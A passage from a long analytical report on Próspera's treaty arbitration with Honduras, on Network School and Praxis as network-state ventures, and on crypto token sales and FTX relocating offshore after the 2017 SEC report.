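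Honduras denies that the 2021 agreement binds it. The zone's Technical Secretary signed for the state but also has commitments to the company, so it is fair to ask whose interests the Secretary represented. The tribunal has postponed this question to a later stage.

Honduras's answer on the Kuwaiti treaty is known mainly from a hostile account, *Próspera Under Attack*, an article in Stone Cold Truth, the newsletter of Donald Trump's long-time ally Roger Stone. Stone writes that Honduras treated the guarantee as still in force for Kuwaitis and refused it to the company only because it was American. That answer alone would be weak, because the clause exists to stop a state from favouring one foreign nationality over another. Honduras has a better argument in the wording of CAFTA-DR, which compares investors "in like circumstances". If no Kuwaiti has ever run a ZEDE, the company may have nobody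 to compare itself with.

The company also has an argument that doesn't depend on Kuwait. CAFTA-DR requires Honduras to treat investors fairly, and the company says Honduras invited it in, approved its plans and then acted against it. In 2014 Honduras's president told the United Nations that the country guaranteed investors stability through international treaties. The company says officials approached Brimen in 2016 and spent months courting him.

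The founders, however, could have known that the court had struck down the previous zones. The company amended its stability agreement on 18 November 2021, days before an election won by a candidate who had promised repeal. Seeking protection against a foreseeable risk is not improper, but it makes it harder to say that the repeal came as a surprise.

### Whether the company had to sue in Honduras first

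The company filed for arbitration in December 2022. Honduras's first major objection was that the company had never challenged the repeal in Honduran courts. In 1988, when Honduras approved the convention that set up ICSID, it inserted a paragraph between the last article and the signatures requiring investors to exhaust all local remedies before going to arbitration. Honduras had apparently not raised this requirement in any of four earlier cases.

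On 26 February 2025 the tribunal rejected the objection. It was inclined to accept that the paragraph had been a valid condition in 1988, despite its odd placement. But Honduras later joined CAFTA-DR, which requires investors to give up any local lawsuit over the same measures before starting arbitration. The tribunal reasoned that Honduras could not require investors both to finish a case in its courts and to abandon it, so the later treaty overrode the earlier condition.

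The tribunal added that a local lawsuit would have been pointless because the Supreme Court had since endorsed the repeal. Honduras's victory in its own court therefore helped the company in the arbitration. Honduras objected that the tribunal should consider the situation in December 2022, before that ruling. The tribunal replied that the rector's case was already pending then and that a second challenge would have ended the same way. The decision did not depend on this reasoning, which is less convincing than the argument from the treaty because the court had upheld the ZEDE law in 2014 and nobody in 2022 could be sure how it would rule.

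The ruling let the case go on but did not decide whether Honduras had broken a treaty. In March 2026 the tribunal refused to split the case into separate stages, so it will consider the remaining objections to its authority together with the merits.

Castro's government had meanwhile tried to avoid such tribunals. In February 2024 it gave notice that Honduras would leave the ICSID convention, and the exit took effect on 25 August. Leaving could not undo the case that the company had filed in 2022. It would not have blocked new claims by American investors either, because CAFTA-DR, Honduras's trade agreement with the United States, also allows arbitration under United Nations rules. To prevent those claims, Honduras would have had to leave or renegotiate the agreement. Honduras has since rejoined the ICSID convention.

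### From $10.7 billion to $1.63 billion

The company first claimed about $10.7 billion, roughly a third of Honduras's annual GDP at the time. It later asked for $1.63 billion in its memorial, but El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026), an article in a Chilean newspaper, still used the original figure in June 2026, eight months after that filing.

According to the memorial, the company got from one sum to the other using calculations by its experts from the consultancy Berkeley Research Group. They started with the company's March 2020 financial plan, which contained four scenarios for the zone's growth, and calculated what each scenario would be worth today.

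| Scenario | Land (acres) | Population by 2049 | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 978 | 80,047 | $1.4 billion |
| Expected | 4,058 | 332,111 | $4.7 billion |
| Optimistic | 10,058 | 823,145 | $9.9 billion |
| Full upside | 30,058 | 1,646,939 | $26.4 billion |

The unweighted average of the four values is $10.6 billion. The most ambitious scenario raises the average to more than twice the value of the scenario the company called "expected". Próspera had 255 physical residents in March 2026, but even the conservative scenario has about 80,000 people living on less than four square kilometres, which is close to the density of Macau.

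The company now says that $10.6 billion was the value of its plan, not the amount it is claiming. To calculate damages, the experts replaced some of the plan's assumptions with figures from comparable places and allowed for the chance that the zone would have failed even if Honduras had left it alone. They did this by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. For example, a venture with a one in five chance of being worth $100 million and a four in five chance of being worth $10 million is valued at $28 million. With both adjustments, the experts valued the company's business without the repeal at $1.69 billion. Subtracting the $63.7 million it is still worth leaves $1.63 billion.

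This is a much more serious estimate, but it still looks generous. The experts' six comparison sites were Shenzhen, Singapore, Hong Kong, Dubai's financial centre and two privately managed Chinese developments. Most are among the world's most famous successes, and the list omits Ciudad Morazán, the small Honduran ZEDE that fell far short of its plan. The adjustment for failure may correct for some of this, but Shenzhen is still not a likely model for Roatán.

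The experts also halved the usual allowance for the risk of doing business in Honduras, reasoning that the zone's autonomy largely insulated it from the country's problems. The company can argue that the calculation must assume Honduras kept its commitments. But a buyer in 2021 would have had to consider that a new government might do what Castro's did, and would have paid less for the business.

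Tribunals have sometimes awarded large sums for projects that had barely begun. The company cites a case in which a tribunal ordered Pakistan to pay more than $4 billion over a mine that the investor never got to build. That investor had a detailed feasibility study, and geologists can measure the copper in the ground far more reliably than anyone can predict how many people would move to a new city.

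A tribunal that distrusted the forecasts could instead base compensation on what investors spent. The company says it has raised and invested about $166 million, though it reports about $120 million elsewhere, and argues that it should recover at least the $166 million. Its full claim is about ten times that amount. The claim would also shrink if the tribunal accepted only the ten-year promise, because most of the forecast income comes after 2032.

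The company would prefer an order restoring its rights for the whole 50 years, plus compensation for the delay, to damages alone. But CAFTA-DR allows a state that loses such a case to pay damages instead of giving the property back. The tribunal can therefore make it expensive for Honduras to break its promise, but it can't make Honduras host the zone. A guarantor country like the one Romer imagined would have run the zone itself.

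### The village next door

The people of Crawfish Rock, a fishing village beside the zone, have the most direct stake in the dispute after the company, but they have no part in the arbitration. In December 2024 and January 2025, the tribunal provisionally turned down all three requests from outsiders to make submissions.

The company cites the village as proof of its benefits. It says 40 per cent of the community depends on Próspera, and that it has provided running water, English classes, an after-school programme and transport for older pupils who would otherwise walk an hour and a half to school. It quotes grateful workers, one of whom says there was "nothing" there before. These benefits may well be real, particularly as the company says the Honduran government had long neglected the village. But the company chose which workers to quote and supplied the 40 per cent figure itself.

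Other villagers have felt powerless as the zone grew around them. Perdomo's *ZEDE Próspera*, an investigation for the Honduran news site Criterio.hn, reports that the zone had quietly taken in 3.1 per cent of the island. Ariel Webster, a 74-year-old fisherman, told Perdomo that "One cent doesn't stand a chance against a dollar". The company's own figures lend some support to this fear, because if two-fifths of a village depends on one employer and benefactor, few people there can risk opposing it. The village also lies outside the zone, so its people could not vote in Próspera even if the residents' seats on the council were filled.

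One dispute is about Duna Residences, an apartment tower at Crawfish Rock. In August 2023 the environment ministry said it had no record of extending the project's environmental licence, according to Criterio.hn's *SERNA no extendió permiso ambiental a Duna Residences en ZEDE Próspera* (2023). ARCAH, a group that opposes the zones, complained that the developers had put up a "monstrous" building anyway. Whether the missing licence matters depends, like the rest of the conflict, on whether Próspera ever had the powers it claims, which include making its own environmental law. If it didn't, the neighbours were entitled to the protection of the national rules all along.

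### A friendlier party returns to power

Próspera had some reason to expect a new government to settle. In its memorial of October 2025, it said it hoped Honduras would "see reason" after the coming election. Nasry Asfura then won for the National Party, which had created the ZEDEs. Trump, who had endorsed Asfura, pardoned Juan Orlando Hernández, a former National Party president convicted of drug trafficking by an American court. Hernández was in office when Próspera was founded.

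Yet the state's lawyers have continued to contest the case. Stone reports that in March 2026 a Honduran lawyer brought them a letter from the company's American law firm inviting the government to formal talks. Javier Canales, the official in charge of international litigation, said no negotiation was under way and refused to sign a receipt. According to Stone, Honduras then filed a brief in the arbitration that was more aggressive than anything from Castro's time and threatened firms in the zone with tax audits. Stone blames Canales personally and calls him a "rogue director".

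The Supreme Court ruling is a simpler explanation. Honduras's lawyers have told the tribunal that nobody can appeal against the ruling. Because it relies on constitutional clauses that can't be amended, Congress can't safely bring the ZEDEs back by passing the same law again. Asfura could pay the company, or offer its tenants a place in one of Honduras's ordinary special economic zones, but he would find it hard to recognise Próspera's government without defying the court.

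Stone also reports that Roatán's municipality declared that 267 businesses in the zone were operating illegally, including the main corporate group, a university and several charities. His newsletter openly campaigns for Próspera, and the article gives neither the date of the notice nor its legal basis, so the number needs some caution. Such a declaration would be consistent with the mayor's position in the 2024 dispute and would cover more than half of the 483 entities the company had registered by March 2026. Clinics and offices with local staff would have to worry about being closed, though it might hardly affect companies that exist only on paper.

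The dispute became a criminal matter in September. On the 15th, Jorge Constantino Colindres, the zone's Technical Secretary, swore in the lawyer Alberto Hernández Franks as "civil prosecutor". According to Infobae, Próspera said the post's duties include enforcing the zone's rules before its arbitrators, forcing payment of unpaid taxes and overseeing rules on public order. Three days later Dagoberto Aspra, the state's chief lawyer, was considering legal action. *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Aspra's office had first considered talks with Próspera.

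On 21 September the office filed a complaint against Colindres and Hernández Franks for treason and usurping public functions. According to the Honduran newspaper El Heraldo, the state's lawyers argue that the 2024 ruling voided every appointment by CAMP, the zones' oversight committee, and everything that followed from those appointments. On this view, Colindres held no valid post and could not appoint anyone, and the two men were claiming powers over taxes and public order that belong to the state. The complaint is not yet a criminal charge. In it, the office asks prosecutors to open an investigation and secure the evidence.

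The appointment was a provocation from the state's point of view, since it created a new public office two years after the court had abolished the zone's legal basis. But treason is a very serious accusation for swearing in an official whose duties are civil and administrative. The accusation may also help the company, which already claims before the tribunal that Honduras has harassed and threatened its staff, and seeks $1 million in moral damages for this.

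Diplomats from the United States, the company's home state, attended the tribunal's hearing in 2024. Officials from Guatemala and the Dominican Republic did too, because CAFTA-DR lets its other members take part. Stone applies much blunter pressure in his article. He warns that Honduras is wasting the goodwill it gained in Washington when Trump backed Asfura, and presents Próspera as a test of whether Honduras is a reliable partner. He is writing as an ally lobbying the president's circle, not stating American policy. Still, Asfura owes something to Trump's endorsement and has reason to take the warning seriously, though so far it has not stopped the state's lawyers.

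### What counts as good-faith investment

The company responded to the complaint the next day by offering talks. According to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026), it proposed that the parties first establish which rules apply to the investment today, and then seek a friendly settlement. The company promised that, if a settlement let it operate, it would attract more than $1 billion to Honduras, about six times what it has raised for itself so far. It said its investment had supported 3,500 jobs at its peak and that uncertainty had since led to job losses and stalled projects.

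The company based its legal argument on the Supreme Court's passage protecting good-faith investment, which the company had called nonsensical in the memorial a year earlier. It has a fair point that it entered under a law that Honduras had passed, promoted and defended in court. It built on land it had acquired, and nobody has shown that it got its permission by fraud. If the passage has any legal effect, it should at least protect the owner of an apartment or a workshop from losing that property because the court later reversed its position.

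It is much less clear that the passage protects what the company values most. The company sells land, but it also provides what it calls "governance-as-a-service", for which it takes a share of the zone's taxes and fees. The court could hardly have meant to abolish the zone's government and also protect the company's right to keep running it for a fee. A settlement that kept the buildings and ended the zone's power to make laws would fit the ruling better, but firms such as Minicircle would then lose the light regulation they came for.

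The company says it raised $148.8 million in a funding round that continued after Honduras had begun to dismantle the regime. In the arbitration, the company uses this as evidence that investors believed in the project. It also shows that the repeal did not cut off the company's funding, though the company fell well short of the $500 million it had hoped to raise by 2025. Anyone who invested after April 2022 could have known that Congress had repealed the law, which makes it harder to claim that they relied on it in good faith.

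Any deal would also have to withstand political opposition in Honduras. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article in a left-wing Spanish outlet, describes popular movements mobilising in October against what they see as a new push to hand over national territory, and says that the ZEDEs had been a heated issue in the 2021 and 2025 election campaigns. The company insists that opposition to the zones never had much public support, and cites a 2022 poll in which only 3 per cent of Castro's voters named them as a main reason for their vote. That suggests few people chose a president because of the ZEDEs, but it doesn't show how many wanted to keep them.

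## Network School and Praxis: communities looking for territory

Próspera's founders obtained legal powers before looking for residents. Balaji Srinivasan, who coined the term "network state", instead recommends gathering people online first and asking governments for legal powers once the group is big enough to bargain. Two projects have tried this. Srinivasan's Network School housed about 200 people in a Malaysian hotel until the local council closed it in July 2026. Praxis, a New York company that calls itself an "internet-native nation", claimed 151,068 citizens in January 2026 but has not yet built homes for them.

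### Srinivasan's sequence

In a 2013 talk to start-up founders, Srinivasan used the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice" and "exit". Citizens who dislike their country's rules can protest and vote, or they can leave. Srinivasan urged Silicon Valley to leave by building a society, ultimately outside the United States, that people choose to join.

In the plan set out in Srinivasan's 2022 book, *The Network State*, a founder first gathers an online community around a shared belief. Its members learn to act together and build trust by meeting in person. They pool their money to buy buildings and land, which can be scattered across many countries. The community publishes a running count of its members, income and property, and when the numbers are large enough, an existing government grants it diplomatic recognition. Hunter, whose commentary *The Network School in Malaysia's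 Forest City* favours the project, writes that such communities could negotiate special arrangements with their host countries before they are recognised.

A community of 50,000 members who earn $60,000 each would have a combined income of $3 billion, more than the output of some small countries. Srinivasan is betting that a government would make concessions to attract a group like that. But a host state gains mainly from the members who move there. If 200 move, they bring $12 million of income, which is unlikely to persuade the state to grant them much autonomy.

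### A hotel across the water from Singapore

Network School opened in 2024 in Forest City, a $100 billion development on man-made land in the Malaysian state of Johor. The Chinese developer had sold many of the flats to investors who never moved in. The Elysian's *How will new countries attract (& keep) citizens?*, an account by someone who went there to help pioneer a new society, describes walking for twenty minutes without passing another person.

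In *Network School*, Mustaffa (2026) found about 200 members living and working at the Forest City Marina Hotel. Most were technology workers, entrepreneurs and content creators, and one was a college dropout from a small town with no technology scene. They paid from $1,500 a month for accommodation, meals, a gym and workshops. That price was for a shared room, and a private one cost $3,000, according to TRP's *Tular Warga Asing Beli Bangunan Di Forest City* (2026), an article on a Malaysian news site. One-bedroom flats nearby rented for as little as $270, so members were paying mainly for the services and each other's company. One member still considered the price cheap, because similar communities in Silicon Valley and the United Arab Emirates could cost three to five times as much.

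Hundreds of people, including school leavers and young families, attended Network School in just under two years, according to The Straits Times' *Crypto boss eyes second act for Malaysia's Forest City*. It is unclear how long they typically stayed. With 200 members, the basic fee would bring in about $3.6 million a year. Srinivasan was planning a $122 million expansion in Malaysia, so most of that money would have had to come from investors.

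### How a city council closed the school

Forest City is a special financial zone, but its exemptions are narrow. The Malaysian government designed it for family offices, which manage the wealth of rich families, and the incentives it announced in 2024 were mainly lower taxes. The school was still subject to immigration and licensing law, so its members needed permission to enter Malaysia like other foreigners, and its operating company needed a business licence from the Iskandar Puteri City Council.

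In July 2026 an activist group, Malaysia Protest 4 Palestine, alleged on social media that the school was hosting Israelis. Malaysia has no diplomatic relations with Israel and bars people travelling on Israeli passports unless they have special permission, but Israelis who enter on another country's passport do not break the law. Immigration officers checked 266 people from 40 countries at the school, and the immigration department said their documents appeared to be in order.

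CNA's *Forest City's Network School says US$122m investment plan on hold* (2026) reported that Srinivasan dismissed the accusation, asked to meet the prime minister and put the expansion on hold. Local people told CNA that the school had been good for business but that anyone who broke immigration law should face action. The authorities widened their investigation and found two violations of licensing law. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia revokes licence of Network School in Forest City* (2026), Johor's chief minister said that no investor could be "placed above the sovereignty of the country's laws", and announced on 21 July that the council had revoked the school's licence and ordered all activities to stop the next day.

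The licensing violations were probably not the main reason the council acted, though they may have been real. The school had operated for almost two years, and the council acted within days of a political row about something else. Srinivasan's book added to the school's problems, since some Malaysians read it as a threat to their sovereignty. A host country has more reason to be suspicious of a company that openly hopes to help found a new country than of an ordinary hostel.

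Honduras is still fighting Próspera in arbitration. Johor needed only one special city council meeting to act against Network School, which had no charter or stability agreement to help it resist.

### The move to Kazakhstan

On the day Johor announced the closure, Srinivasan signed a memorandum with Kazakhstan's ministry of artificial intelligence to move the school's headquarters to the capital, Astana, according to lifenews.kz's *Новый единорог со штаб-квартирой в Казахстане*. BAQ.KZ's *Network School официально запустили в Астане* reported that the school opened there in Alem.ai, an AI centre the government had built. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev later gave Srinivasan a state decoration for promoting AI and innovation, according to Qazinform's *Network School founder Balaji Srinivasan presents Kazakhstan expansion priorities*.

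The memorandum runs for five years. Profit.kz's *В Казахстане откроют первый кампус Network School* lists its main subjects as AI courses, support for start-ups, joint research, a campus and recruiting foreign specialists. None of these is an exemption from Kazakh law, though the two sides also agreed to look for better ways to attract foreign specialists and companies, which might mean easier visas. In late July the prime minister and Srinivasan discussed a privately financed "Network City" in the Burabai area. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advances Regional AI Ambitions Through New Technology Hub* (2026) describes it as a place with courses, shared offices and conferences.

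In October Srinivasan said Kazakhstan would provide permits and a platform, while the school would provide capital, talent and execution. Kazakhstan could therefore close the school much as Johor did, by withdrawing a permit. Companies that want different law in Astana can already get it from the Astana International Financial Centre, a zone created by the state that has its own court and commercial rules based on English law. The centre's representatives took part in the school's launch, but any firm can apply to register with the centre without joining an online community.

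Investors still backed the school after the closure. In October the crypto fund Polychain said it was leading a funding round that valued the school at $2 billion, joined by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Coinbase. That is about $10 million for each of the 200 members in Malaysia, so the investors are presumably paying for what the school might become.

The school could leave Malaysia quickly because it operated from a hotel and an office. In Srinivasan's sequence, however, communities buy land as they grow. A community with $100 million in buildings can't move to Astana in a few weeks, and the host government would know that when it negotiated. Buying land would therefore weaken the threat of exit, on which the approach depends.

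### Praxis's money and members

Dryden Brown and Charlie Callinan founded Praxis in 2019 and had raised $19.2 million by the end of 2023. Their investors included Pronomos Capital, Sam Altman's Apollo Projects and Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research.

In October 2024 Brown announced another $525 million in financing, of which about $500 million was to come from GEM Digital, a crypto investment firm. The financing depends on milestones, and Praxis can use GEM's part only after it has listed crypto tokens on a public exchange. Pérez (2026), in *"Nación" de personas con "estándares de belleza europeo-occidentales"*, reports that Peter Thiel declined to invest directly because he doubted that Praxis could carry out the project.

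Praxis's membership figures measure very different levels of commitment.

| Date of figure | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Members, according to Praxis | 2,043 |
| January 2026 | "Citizens", according to Praxis | 151,068 |
| September 2026 | People committed to moving, according to Praxis | more than 2,500 |
| November 2026 | Members who formally said they wanted to move to Uruguay | 430 |
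| Planned for 2027 | Homes that members will rent in Uruguay | 150 |

The number of members rose 74-fold in 21 months, probably more because the definition of membership loosened than because many more people plan to settle. Praxis also says that companies founded by its members are worth more than $1.1 trillion in total. Even if that is true, the members have not pledged their companies to the project. The 430 people who formally expressed an interest in moving are fewer than 3 in every 1,000 citizens, and they did not commit to moving. If two or three people share each home, the 150 homes will house 300 to 450 people.

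### The search for a site, and the "Freedom Cities"

Brown and Callinan began by proposing a financial centre to the vice-president of Ghana in 2019. They later planned a city of 10,000 people on the Mediterranean, but decided the region was too close to active conflicts. In 2024 Brown travelled to Greenland and talked to politicians there. He had hoped to buy the island and offer its people independence from Denmark, but concluded that they found the idea of being bought humiliating.

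In 2025 Brown chose a site in his home country for the new city, Atlas. It would stand on federal land at Vandenberg, a Space Force base in California about an hour north of Santa Barbara. California is an odd choice for a company looking for light regulation, but Brown had reason to hope that the federal government would make an exception.

In a campaign video in March 2023, Donald Trump proposed a contest to charter up to ten "Freedom Cities" on undeveloped federal land. He talked mainly about cheaper homes, new industries and flying vehicles. After the 2024 election, lobbyists, some of them connected to Próspera, pressed for zones where companies could test drugs or build nuclear reactors without prior approval from the usual federal agencies. Some investors suggested putting one in Greenland.

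These cities would need an exemption from federal law as well as land, and buying land would not provide one. If a biotechnology company bought 1,000 acres of Nevada desert from the government, it would still need the FDA's approval to sell a drug, and Nevada's laws would apply too. Some agencies can grant waivers, but an exemption as broad as the lobbyists want would need an act of Congress.

By late 2026 no Freedom City seems to have obtained either a site or a law of its own. The Trump administration wants to sell some public land, but *Trump administration plan to sell public lands draws congressional pushback* (WyoFile, 2026) reported in November that officials had given no details of what they might sell. *Bipartisan group in Congress pitches bill to block 'backdoor' public lands sales* (Cohen, 2026) describes a bill that would keep such sales out of budget reconciliation, which lets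 the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority. Without that procedure, supporters of a Freedom City on purchased public land would probably need votes from both parties just to get the land.

### Praxis settles for Uruguayan law

In September 2026 Brown announced that Praxis had chosen Uruguay. It will join +Colonia, a new town that the Argentine entrepreneur Eduardo Bastitta is building on the Río de la Plata, about an hour by ferry from Buenos Aires. Infobae's *Seguidores de las utopías tecnológicas quieren construir en Uruguay la ciudad* (2026), a translated New York Times report, describes the agreement as largely non-binding. Under it, Praxis would start buying land by the end of 2027. Pérez points out that the $1 billion Praxis has announced is a projection. That figure is more than 50 times what Praxis had raised by 2023.

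Praxis once said it would need a special legal and regulatory environment, but Brown now says self-government is not an immediate requirement and Praxis will operate under existing Uruguayan law. According to Infobae, Uruguay already met nearly all the legal conditions Praxis members wanted, because it offers newcomers tax exemptions and an easy path to residence and citizenship. Praxis's website describes the project as private homes, a resort and residencies for artists, musicians and founders, according to El Observador's *Orsi se reunió con el fundador de Praxis*.

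President Yamandú Orsi met Brown in New York that month and welcomed the plan as part of making Uruguay a regional centre for AI. Local politicians were warier, partly because of Praxis's ideology. An internal branding guide had praised "traditional, European/Western beauty standards". In November Bastitta answered questions from the Colonia departmental council for more than three hours. *Propietario de +Colonia defendió acuerdo con Praxis* (Abella, 2026) reports that he denied that Praxis was "techno-fascist" or would have its own rules. According to Carmelo Portal's *Praxis en Colonia*, he said its members would pay the same taxes as everyone else.

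The national government took the same line. Alejandro Sánchez, the secretary-general of the presidency, said publicly that anyone could invest in Uruguay if they obeyed its laws. In la diaria's *Alejandro Sánchez se reunió con ediles del FA de Colonia* (2026), a councillor who met him on 19 November says Sánchez ruled out any exceptions and added that Praxis had not yet started any procedure with a state agency. The councillor also said that the departmental council could approve something different. That might help with local matters such as planning permission, but a department can't exempt a company from national law.

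### Why the first residents are the hardest to get

Even a community with a friendly host has to persuade people to live in a place that has almost nothing. The writer Tomás Pueyo explains in *The Cold Start Problem of New Cities & States* that a city becomes much more valuable to its residents as it grows, because people come for the jobs, shops and friends that other people bring. A city of a million can therefore attract another hundred people more easily than an empty field can attract its first hundred.

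Pueyo argues that each tenfold increase in population is about as hard as the one before, so growing from one resident to 10,000 takes four steps of similar difficulty. If one settlement in ten completed each step, only one in 10,000 would reach 10,000 residents. His evidence is that larger cities are progressively rarer. This is suggestive, but most villages never try to become cities, so their number is weak evidence of the chances of a well-funded project that is trying.

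His historical examples are stronger. Dubai attracted shipping companies with free warehouses, no trade taxes and protection for their ships. Merchants followed, then banks and insurers. This process took about two centuries. Singapore already had nearly two million people and a major port when it became independent in 1965. Both places offered something useful before most of their residents arrived.

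By Pueyo's estimates, a town needs a few hundred people to support a school and a few thousand for a clinic. Network School avoided some of these limits by renting what it lacked. The hotel supplied housing and meals, and members who worked remotely brought their jobs with them. It did less well with things that are hard to buy. The Wall Street Journal reported complaints of mouldy rooms, dead nightlife and too few women. Srinivasan replied that hundreds of women, families and children had been there and that nobody came for the nightlife, according to Hindustan Times' *Malaysia closes Balaji Srinivasan's Network School after 2 years*. That is a fair defence of a course lasting a few months, but people choosing where to settle care about such things, and Pueyo lists a dating pool among city residents' basic needs.

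Praxis is relying on +Colonia, a development that others are already building. Bastitta says it has $290 million in commitments, several buildings under construction and hundreds of flats sold. Praxis's members would therefore have neighbours and shops from the start, with two capital cities within reach, but Praxis would give up the chance to design everything itself on an empty site.

Pueyo's list of what residents need doesn't include looser rules, but they could still help a new city if they brought employers, as Dubai's tax policy did. Próspera tried this with its clinics and still has few physical residents, so unusual laws are not enough by themselves. But its laws did give a few companies a reason to come, and Network School and Praxis have no unusual laws to offer.

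### Whether any company escaped a rule

Neither project appears to have freed a company from any rule. For example, a hypothetical Network School member owns a Delaware company that sells a budgeting app to Americans. When she moves to Forest City, American consumer law still covers the app and Delaware law still governs the company. She also becomes subject to Malaysian immigration law, and perhaps Malaysian tax. When she moves with the school to Astana, Kazakh rules replace the Malaysian ones.

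Some members probably did escape restrictions or taxes by moving. A crypto trader from China, where the government has banned the business, could work more freely in Malaysia. But that freedom would come from Malaysian law, which would apply equally to a trader who rented a $270 flat nearby instead of joining the school. Members can also lower their personal taxes by moving, unless they are American citizens, who still owe American tax abroad. Srinivasan has given up his American citizenship and is now a citizen of Singapore.

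## Crypto companies that left the United States after 2017

A company that sells digital tokens can change countries with little more than a new registration because, unlike Network School and Praxis, it doesn't need a host with land or a hotel. In July 2017 the American securities regulator warned that many token sales came under its rules, and three researchers later compared where companies held these sales before and after the warning. Two large crypto exchanges, FTX and Binance, always kept their main businesses outside the United States, but American courts still convicted both founders.

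### A warning about token sales

Start-ups raise money through initial coin offerings by selling tokens. Some tokens promise a share of future profits, and others give access to a service the start-up hopes to build. A company that sells shares to the American public normally has to register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and disclose its finances. Many token sellers skipped this step because they believed that a token giving access to a service was not a security, the legal category that includes shares.

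On 25 July 2017 the SEC published the DAO Report, which found that tokens sold by The DAO, an online organisation, to fund projects were securities. The SEC applied the Howey test, under which an investment is a security if people put money into a shared venture and expect to profit from other people's work. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2017) singled out the last condition, which the DAO tokens met. The SEC (2017) said that whether other tokens were securities would depend on the facts of each sale. Congress had passed no new law, but the same reasoning applied to many other tokens, and the SEC went on to act against unregistered sales.

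Another law firm, WilmerHale, quoted the passage most relevant to relocation, which applies the law to "those who offer and sell securities in the United States". This is a market-access rule, so a token seller that moved to Switzerland could escape it only by turning away American buyers, as some sellers had done before the report.

### Token sales before and after

In *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, Krishna Sharma, Khemraj Bhatt and Indra Giri examine whether sales shifted to Europe, which had no comparable crackdown in mid-2017. They collected data on 2,276 offerings from January 2014 to December 2021 and confirmed about 78 per cent of them in more than one source. They assigned each offering to one of eight world regions, using the address of the registered company when they could find it.

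| | Offerings before July 2017 | Offerings from July 2017 | Monthly average before | Monthly average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 109 | 1,008 | 2.6 | 18.7 |
| Other seven regions, total | 145 | 1,014 | 3.5 | 18.8 |
| Other seven regions, average | 21 | 145 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

Europe gained 16.1 offerings a month, while the average other region gained 2.2. The study's main estimate is the difference, 13.9 a month. Its standard error is 6.6, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 27.

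The estimate probably exaggerates the shift. Token sales boomed worldwide in 2017 and 2018, and Europe started with about five times as many as the average other region. If sales had grown tenfold everywhere, Europe would have gone from 2.6 to 26 a month and the average other region from 0.5 to 5. Europe would then have gained about 19 more sales a month than the others, even if no companies had moved there from abroad.

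Growth rates give a fairer comparison. Offerings grew 7.2-fold in Europe and 5.4-fold elsewhere, so Europe had 32 per cent more than if it had grown at the same rate as elsewhere. That is about 250 extra offerings over four and a half years, or four to five a month. The researchers also get 32 per cent from a Poisson model, which compares proportional growth, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 per cent.

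Europe's share of the world's offerings rose from 43 to 50 per cent. Its share of the money raised grew more, from 34 to 48 per cent, but the researchers had no amounts for 38 per cent of the projects. The largest 5 per cent of offerings raised about 65 per cent of the money, so a few big sales could have produced the larger increase.

In another check, the researchers treated each of the other regions in turn as the one affected. They estimated 4.4 extra offerings a month for Asia and 1.3 for North America, both far below the estimate for Europe. Offerings in Europe showed no unusual growth before July 2017 and jumped right after. This evidence is less convincing than it looks, because the worldwide boom began at about the same time and would have produced a bigger jump in any region that was already large.

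Leaving out Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar cut the main estimate from 13.9 to 5.7. Several of these places had offered early guidance or laws designed to attract crypto companies, which fits the idea that sellers chose locations for their rules.

### Did the sellers come from America?

North America's estimate was slightly positive, whereas one would expect the region to have fallen behind the others if American companies had left in large numbers. It might have grown even faster without the SEC's warning. The researchers counted offerings by place and did not trace companies, so they cannot show that any particular seller left the United States. Many of the extra European sellers may have been new companies that chose Europe from the start.

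Other governments were changing their rules too. China banned bitcoin exchanges in 2017, and KuCoin, an exchange that began in China, moved to Singapore. Any Chinese token sellers that registered in Switzerland would appear in the data to be responding to the SEC. The Swiss guidance and the new laws in Malta, Gibraltar and Liechtenstein might have drawn companies regardless of what the SEC did. Once specialist lawyers had gathered in those places, later sellers had another reason to come.

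Sharma, Bhatt and Giri accept that they cannot separate these causes. They cite an earlier study by Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, which found that restrictions in one country went along with a short-run rise in offerings elsewhere. Some displacement therefore seems likely, but the evidence supports only a modest shift.

The shift was modest, even though token sales are among the cheapest activities to move. A token seller needs software, a website and a document describing the project, and buyers anywhere can pay in cryptocurrency without a local bank or stockbroker. If a founder in Denver registered a company in Malta to hold the sale, the researchers would count her offering as European even if her home, office and programmers stayed in Denver.

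### FTX in the Bahamas

Digital Money Box's *FTX Relocates From Hong Kong to Bitcoin-Friendly Bahamas* reported that FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in September 2021 but remained incorporated in Antigua and Barbuda. Critical operations stayed in Hong Kong at first, according to The Block's *FTX will begin to move key operations to Bahamas*. In Blockworks' *Bankman-Fried Says FTX No Longer Calls Hong Kong ‘Home’*, Bankman-Fried praised a 2020 Bahamian law that set comprehensive rules for crypto exchanges. Other reasons to move were China's crackdown on crypto and Hong Kong's strict quarantine for arriving travellers, which the Bahamas did not have.

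Bahamian law also allowed business that American regulators would have stopped. Yesha Yadav, a law professor, told Fortune (2022) that the law would have permitted "insanely leveraged derivatives exposure", meaning very large bets made mostly with borrowed money.

The Bahamas hoped for a new industry in return. Prime Minister Philip Davis (2021) said in *Remarks* that the move would show financial technology companies that the country was "open for business". He later joined Bankman-Fried to break ground on a $60 million headquarters that was supposed to help create 400 jobs, but Fortune (2022) found that the builders never started work. The rival exchange OKX opened an office in Nassau in November 2022 and cited the crypto law as a key reason.

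FTX collapsed that same month, when customers rushed to withdraw deposits that Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm, Alameda, spend. According to *Memorandum Opinion* (2023) by Lewis Kaplan, the judge in the case, prosecutors in New York charged Bankman-Fried on 9 December, and Bahamian police arrested him three days later. He consented to extradition and was in American custody by 21 December.

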